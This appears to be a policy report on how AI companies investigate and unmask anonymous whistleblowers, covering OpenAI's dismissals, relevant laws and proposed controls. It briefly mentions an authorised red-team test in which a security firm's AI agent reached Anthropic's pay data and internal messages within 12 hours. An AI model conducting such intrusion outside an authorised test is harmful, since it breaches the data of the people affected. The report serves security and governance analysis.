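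The three researchers had campaigned inside the company, under their own names, to keep the workings of AI systems visible to people. Dr C at West Suffolk also came under suspicion after complaining openly. But the cases differ because at least two of the researchers had regular contact with outside safety groups through their jobs. Even a neutral search for people who might have shared model designs would probably have reached them.

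Koch and his co-authors see the dismissals as a sign that companies cannot police themselves. Days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with independent evaluators. The timing is awkward, but a company that works with outside evaluators also has a stronger reason to control what information they receive. It could reasonably punish an employee for sending them unrelated designs in a private chat, but it would be much harder to justify punishing someone for answering their questions about an incident they were investigating.

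Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked in a letter of 29 October what the three people OpenAI dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

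Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may deter other staff. The researchers wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak", and Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. All three have an interest in saying so. But when a company dismisses people without explaining which disclosure was forbidden, other employees have to guess, and cautious ones will avoid legitimate conversations as well as improper ones.

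In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had previously sent the board a memo warning that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not answered it in more than a week.

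### The threat from spies and rivals

AI companies have better reasons to investigate leaks than Barclays had to trace a letter about a hiring decision. A model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, are enormously expensive to train, and anyone who copies them has the model. Knowledge of a design, which a single sentence may be enough to pass on, can be valuable even without the weights because it lets a rival skip the experiments that failed.

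On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he found documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia using an AI tool meant for employees.

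The arrest came nearly two weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. It is good evidence that the company faces serious threats from insiders, but it does not explain the earlier investigation, which reportedly began with the Astra article.

Staff had worried about OpenAI's security for years. Five people told Reuters that employees had warned its leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared about keeping up with competitors more than security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, and that the widely shared code does not contain the weights. In August the executive in charge of a new security effort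 reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to this work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also had lapses. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Miao, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a test by Cathedral, a security firm in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities. Cathedral attacked outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic said the test affected only "limited" systems and did not reach model weights or code.

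Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) argue for tighter controls on what employees can see. Such controls protect secrets before anyone takes them, whereas an investigation begins after the information is out. Finding the source cannot make a design secret again once a newspaper has described it. It can only prevent the same person from disclosing more, or discourage others.

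The case for secrecy also depends on the information. A rival gains a great deal from the details of a training method but much less from learning that a company skipped a safety test. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee who thinks a company is hiding such an incident may see no way to reveal it except by leaking. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

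### More investigators

The companies are hiring people who know how to find spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which Reuters compiled:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

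Hiring for these roles more than doubled in a year at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with several weeks of 2026 still to go. Both companies were also growing quickly, so the figures do not show how much the share of staff doing this work has grown. The "counterintelligence" category also includes people who study foreign hackers and may never investigate a colleague. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

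Miao describes an OpenAI advert for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. The investigator gathers evidence from system logs, access records, digital forensics and interviews, and works with human resources and the legal department. In early 2024 the company had advertised a more junior version of the job that required three years' experience. An Anthropic advert for an insider-risk investigator includes "sensitive interviews" with employees and asks applicants to use Claude to speed up investigations. The advert shows that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wants AI to help investigate staff, but it does not show that Anthropic uses Claude to look for journalists' sources.

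The head of the security firm Strider says in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) that big technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. If so, it makes sense for them to hire from intelligence agencies. But someone who has spent a career looking for foreign agents may be inclined to see an unexplained disclosure as a hostile act.

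### What AI laws forbid

The main laws and proposals written for AI deal with retaliation much more directly than with searches.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing or silencing employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

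This would probably cover many safety researchers, but not if they reported only to a journalist or an outside evaluator. An employee who told The Information about Astra would not have been covered, however dangerous the model was.

SB 53 does not expressly ban searches for a whistleblower, but it requires the larger developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process and monthly updates. If a company traced an employee who had used this process, the employee could argue that the process was never anonymous and so broke the law. The argument seems good but is untested. When companies brief their directors and officers each quarter, the Act also requires them to withhold a report from any director or officer accused in it. Barclays, by contrast, sent Staley a monthly summary that listed the cases about the executive he had helped to hire.

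For searches of personal phones, a more general California law limits when employers can ask staff to reveal personal messages. It makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A company investigating a leak would naturally rely on that exception.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed that June left out employee protections that had been in an earlier draft. Unless later amendments restored them, staff in New York depend mainly on the state's general labour law, which forbids retaliation for reporting illegal acts or substantial dangers to the public.

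The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand the protections under discussion. The bill, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would forbid employers to dismiss, threaten, harass or otherwise punish people who report AI dangers or violations to the government or within the company. It does not ban searches for a whistleblower as such. An employee whom investigators repeatedly pressed to confess might be able to claim harassment, but that claim would be harder to make about a search of Slack.

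The bill would fill one important gap. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are legal. They also describe how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

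Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive's confidentiality rules and protections against retaliation to reports of breaches of the Act. It is unclear whether the confidentiality rules apply to an employer that never knew the reporter's name. The directive will probably be of little use to someone employed entirely in San Francisco.

### What the companies promise

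In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed the text.

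One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such agreements silence people whose names the company knows, so dropping them does not help someone who wants to remain anonymous.

The published policies offer part of what the letter asked for. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, provides an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of powerful models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. Google's code of conduct also forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations.

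A company can promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers without promising not to search for them. It could learn a whistleblower's name, do nothing to that person and still say it had kept its promise. An anonymous hotline implies that the company will not try to identify callers, but employees would be safer with an explicit commitment that states any exceptions. Barclays had such a rule in 2015, and it at least gave the whistleblowing office something definite to cite when it told the security team to stop.

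An anonymous hotline does not necessarily protect an employee who also talks to a journalist. If the employee reports a danger internally, gets no answer and then goes to the press, the company may investigate the leak. Its software could then find the facts from the article in messages the employee exchanged with colleagues while preparing the internal report.

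## Controls that would deter unmasking at an AI company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who anonymously used the company's hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced it in January, does not contain that ban. OpenAI now assures staff that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous reporter.

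The assurance covers only evidence of where a message came from. A security team can still look up who had access to the facts in it, as OpenAI's special version of ChatGPT reportedly does with news articles. OpenAI may have thought the ban unnecessary, or moved it to an internal document. The new policy also lists media leaks as misconduct and lets the security team lead some investigations.

Restoring the ban on tracing whistleblowers would be a good start, but the company would also need controls that still work when a senior person wants to break the ban. Barclays had strict limits on tracing too, and its chief executive ignored them.

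### A ban that covers failed searches

The company could adopt a rule that nobody there may take any step to identify who made an anonymous report of wrongdoing or danger unless the whistleblowing office has approved that step in writing. An unapproved search would break the rule even if it identified nobody.

The ban should apply to reports sent through any channel. OpenAI's old rule covered only the hotline, so it would not have protected someone who sent a letter to a director, as the Barclays writers did. The ban should also apply regardless of who the author seems to be, since Staley decided that a shareholder's letter fell outside the policy. It should cover failed searches too, so that executives get no credit for failing to identify the author. The PRA gave Staley such credit when it set his fine.

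A ban on unmasking also has to protect people who report dangers that don't violate any rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) recommends that California protect people who disclose risks to public safety even if no company policy is violated. A ban limited to reports of misconduct would not protect an engineer who warns that a model is dangerous even though it passed every required test.

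Under these controls, the company will sometimes never learn who sent a spiteful letter. It could still search for the sender on the few grounds that justify doing so, such as a credible threat of violence.

### Decisions outside the accused person's chain of command

Staley judged a letter that was partly about him, and a West Suffolk executive led the search for someone who had criticised her decision. An independent director should therefore decide any request to unmask a whistleblower that comes from, or concerns, a senior executive, and the whistleblowing office can decide the rest.

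AI companies' published policies offer weak protection against unmasking. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report concerns at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer has published, but found no separate procedure for allegations against senior leaders. The policy also left unclear how independent the compliance team, which runs the hotline, is from executives.

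At Anthropic, reports of safety policy breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A complaint about the chief executive would therefore reach one of his close colleagues.

The director also needs a lawyer from outside the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels at the time ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role in those channels.

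This control costs money and takes time. An outside director may need days to understand a disputed safety test and, if part-time, may be hard to reach. The company should name a deputy and pay for technical advisers whom its executives do not choose.

### Written approval and a record of every query

Before an AI company's security team tries to identify a whistleblower, it should require an approval number from the whistleblowing office, rather than take an executive's word that the search has been cleared, as Group Security did at Barclays. Each approval should cover one search method and expire after a few days.

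A security team investigating a leak may not realise that it is looking for a whistleblower. Before trying to identify any source, the team should send the article or letter to the whistleblowing office, which would have one working day to say whether the document describes wrongdoing or danger. If the office says it does not, the team can carry on without further approval. The office would need someone on call, and every ordinary leak investigation would start up to a day later.

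A tool like OpenAI's should require an approval number before it searches for a source. For each query it should save the user's name, the exact question, the files and messages it searched, and the names it returned. At West Suffolk, nobody could later explain how managers had cut 201 suspects to 131. A complete record would let an auditor repeat each step and see whether investigators had singled out people who had complained before.

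The security team must not be able to edit or delete these records. Because the records contain lists of suspects, only the whistleblowing office and an outside auditor should be able to read them. The same logging should cover the general AI assistants that employees use to search company documents. Otherwise, an executive could paste the letter into an assistant that isn't logged. This means storing more information about what ordinary staff look up, which some will reasonably dislike.

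No log will catch a manager who asks colleagues to guess the author. For that, the company depends on someone speaking up.

### A way for security staff to report an order

An analyst who receives an improper order should be able to call the independent director and wait for an answer before carrying it out. Several people at Barclays knew about Staley's July search while it was under way, but none stopped it. This control will cause some friction within the security team, since analysts will occasionally question orders that turn out to be proper.

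OpenAI lists its Global Security Investigations team among the places where staff can report misconduct. That is a poor choice for an analyst on the team whose manager has ordered them to unmask a whistleblower.

An analyst who refuses to trace a letter writer would also need protection. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators from AIWI and a research group, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, recommends protecting employees who refuse an order that would break the law. But the analyst may not qualify where no law bans the search itself. AIWI warns that internal policies generally give employees no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says so. The company should therefore write protection for refusing such searches into employment contracts.

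### Training, pay and a yearly count

Barclays exempted its directors and senior managers from whistleblowing training. At an AI company, people in these roles should practise handling an anonymous letter that accuses the chief executive, with the actual head of security taking part. This takes a few hours a year.

Tying pay to compliance gives an executive a personal reason not to unmask whistleblowers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests a similar approach to safety rules in general, with bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. The company should set in advance the minimum pay an executive would lose for a violation, so that a sympathetic board cannot let the executive off.

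Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. A penalty that affected only cash bonuses would therefore miss a large part of their pay. An executive who orders an unapproved search could lose all shares due to vest in the following year.

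However, a company could turn such a clause against its critics. OpenAI once used the threat of lost equity to keep departing staff quiet. The contract should therefore limit the penalty to breaches of the search ban and let only independent directors impose it.

Finally, the whistleblowing office should give the board and an outside body a yearly count of approved searches, refused requests and breaches, much as the Prudential Regulation Authority required of Barclays. The Barclays board and most of West Suffolk's non-executives learned of their organisations' searches too late to stop them. According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy does not mention regular reports to the board on how its whistleblowing system is working.

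Anthropic has gone further by promising internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy. AIWI wants companies to publish figures on how staff use their reporting systems and what happens to those staff afterwards. Counts of searches for a whistleblower's identity are safer kept confidential at first. If a company received only one anonymous report in a year, publishing "one refused request" would reveal that somebody had tried to trace its author.

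### An anonymous letter about a withheld test

Suppose an independent director of an AI company receives an unsigned letter. The writer says that a new model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 12 of 40 attempts in a March test, and that the chief executive left the result out of the April safety report. Only 25 people could open the results, and three of them had objected to the model's release.

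1. The director sends the letter to the whistleblowing office and does not show it to the chief executive. Another director tells him about it anyway.
2. The chief executive asks the head of security to find the author, because the letter contains confidential test data. The head of security has no approval number, so the tracing tool will not run. He forwards the request to the whistleblowing office.
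3. The office sees that the chief executive approved both the release and the report. It passes the decision to the independent director.
4. The director refuses the search in writing the next day. The letter reports a danger, the person asking has an interest in it, and the company can check the allegation without knowing who wrote it. The letter went only to the board, so there is also no sign that a secret has left the company.
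5. An outside evaluator compares the original records of every test from February to April with the published report. Asking for three months of tests, instead of the one in the letter, avoids drawing attention to the 25 people. The evaluator finds the 12 answers, and the company restricts the model while it investigates why the report omitted them.
6. The chief executive tells a security analyst that the director has now cleared the search. The analyst asks for the approval number, gets none and calls the director. The chief executive loses a year's shares, although nobody has traced anything, and the yearly count includes one refused request and one breach.

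Without these controls, the tool might have produced the 25 names within minutes. The security team would probably have started with the three objectors, even though someone else might have written the letter.

The chief executive still gets a fair hearing. He might show that the test used a faulty copy of the model, or that a later test replaced its results. The evaluator can check this explanation too. If the evaluator confirms it, the director should tell everyone who saw the letter that the allegation was wrong.

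The result might be less clear if the company had deleted the test records. The director could then ask the author for help through the hotline, without asking for a name. If the author didn't reply, the director might never find out what happened, but could still ask why the records were missing.

### The Barclays search under the same procedure

| Date in 2016 | What happened | What the procedure would require |
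|---|---|---|
| 21–23 June | The letter reached a board member, and Staley soon had a copy | The board member sends it to the whistleblowing office, and Staley gets no copy |
| 28 June | Staley asked Group Security to find the author | Group Security has no approval, refuses and reports the request |
| 29 June | Colleagues advised Staley to stop, but Group Compliance kept no record of it | An independent director refuses in writing and tells the rest of the board |
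| 11 July | Staley told Group Security that he had clearance | Group Security asks for the approval number and learns that there isn't one |
| 12–27 July | An analyst got help from a US postal inspector | The analyst needs approval to contact outsiders and can report the order |
| 3–5 August | The search ended for lack of leads | The failed search counts as a breach and costs Staley a fixed amount of pay |

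The procedure would first have stopped Staley on 28 June, though his colleagues stopped that search anyway. The procedure would have helped most on 11 July, when he would already have had a written refusal and could not have supplied an approval number.

These controls are weakest against a head of security who helps the chief executive despite them. In 2016 the envelope went to a postal inspector rather than through a company search tool, so a query log would not have recorded it. At that point the procedure would have depended on the analyst in the United States calling to report it.

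### What does not carry over from banking

Staley needed regulators' approval to run a bank, and they could fine him personally for carelessness. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent regime. Regulators could also investigate Staley's search for the whistleblower once Barclays' board discovered it, whereas an AI company's board might keep such a discovery to itself.

To put AI executives in Staley's position, a legislature would have to create:

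- a regulator that can demand documents, question staff and understand the technology
- a definition of the companies and senior posts the regime covers
- a personal duty on people in those posts, ideally an express ban on unapproved searches
- a power to fine those people, with a right of appeal and a rule that the company cannot pay for them
- a system for approving senior managers, if the regulator is to be able to remove them.

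Copying the UK's formula for fines would not work well. The PRA set Staley's fine at 10% of his annual income, before his discount, but a founder might have a salary of $100,000 and shares worth billions. Ten percent of that salary would be only $10,000. The law would need to count shares or set a substantial minimum fine.

Approving managers is the most ambitious part, because someone would have to decide who is fit to run an AI company. A state could leave it out, ban searches for anonymous whistleblowers and let its attorney general fine the people who order them. This would be much quicker to set up, but it would lack the regular supervision that lets a bank regulator ask questions before anyone complains, so the yearly count would matter more.

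### What others have proposed, and who objected

Most published proposals deal with retaliation. Ganz and Koch propose an anonymous internal channel that is independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. They would fine companies a share of revenue, because AI companies can treat ordinary payouts as a cost of doing business. A 1% fine would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make individual managers criminally liable for retaliation.

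Their guide proposes protecting people whom the employer wrongly believes to be whistleblowers, which would help some victims of a search. It also proposes a presumption that any dismissal or discipline within 90 days of a report was retaliation, but an employer could learn a whistleblower's name and avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day. The guide does not propose a ban on searching. An express ban like Japan's would deal with the search itself.

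*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, and only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. Beri and Baker caution that famous cases probably understate how common anonymity is, since a named person makes a better news story.

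One recommendation is a central whistleblower office for the AI industry, which would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Reporting through a lawyer would help even if the office were careless. In Texas, the medical board gave the nurses' complaint to a sheriff who was trying to identify them. An office that never learned a whistleblower's name could not pass it on, though it would still have to keep identifying details in the report from reaching the employer.

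AI developers have resisted some of these ideas. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked developers in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Legislators can address much of the concern about company secrets by specifying who may receive a report. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that proper protections can avoid trade-secret violations. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that US law protect disclosures to the public, because such protection would have no precedent there. This makes their proposal easier for companies to accept, but leaves journalists' sources unprotected. A ban on trying to identify whistleblowers,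 by contrast, does not authorise any disclosure.

Agreement on stronger whistleblower protection may be broader than the lobbying suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a surprising consensus in favor of it, even after the bitter dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Objections to the procedure

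Companies can fairly object that waiting for approval would slow their response to espionage. If someone is copying a model's weights, the security team must find and block the account at once, and the procedure should allow this without approval. The team should then tell the whistleblowing office within a day. When the information has already leaked, speed matters much less. The team can change passwords, restrict access and preserve records immediately, then wait for permission before trying to identify who disclosed it.

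A spy could try to exploit the rule by attaching a safety complaint to stolen files, but the office could still approve a search for someone who took secrets unrelated to the complaint. The procedure would not apply to a case like the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, because there was no report to protect.

Most leaks probably have nothing to do with danger. AIWI (2026) identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. Even if one company had opened 50 leak investigations that year and all sixteen cases were among them, the other 34 investigations could have gone ahead after the one-day check.

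The harder cases are disclosures that mix a warning with a secret, like the article about Astra. AIWI's list also includes a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which some people would call a policy disagreement. The whistleblowing office would have to decide which disclosures count as whistleblowing. It would sometimes protect a source who only wanted to gossip, but that is a smaller mistake than exposing someone who reported a real danger.

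False reports are a more serious problem. An engineer falsely accused of hiding a test result could lose her colleagues' trust, even after an investigation clears her. AI companies can often check such claims against computer records, and the exception for knowingly false reports would allow a search for the accuser in the clearest cases. In other cases, the engineer would never learn who had accused her. The company can correct the record and pay for her legal advice, but it cannot fully make up for the harm to her.

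A founder who controls the board is the hardest person to deter. He can replace the independent director, rewrite the policy and appoint a friend to run the whistleblowing office. If he is a billionaire, losing a year's shares may mean little to him. OpenAI removed its search ban, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule, whatever its reason.

The company can make a secret search harder by putting the ban in employees' contracts, giving staff several months' notice of any change, and having the whistleblowing office send its count directly to the outside body. A founder would then need more people's help and would leave more evidence. But if he is willing to dismiss those people, only a law that binds him personally, enforced by someone he cannot dismiss, is likely to stop him.
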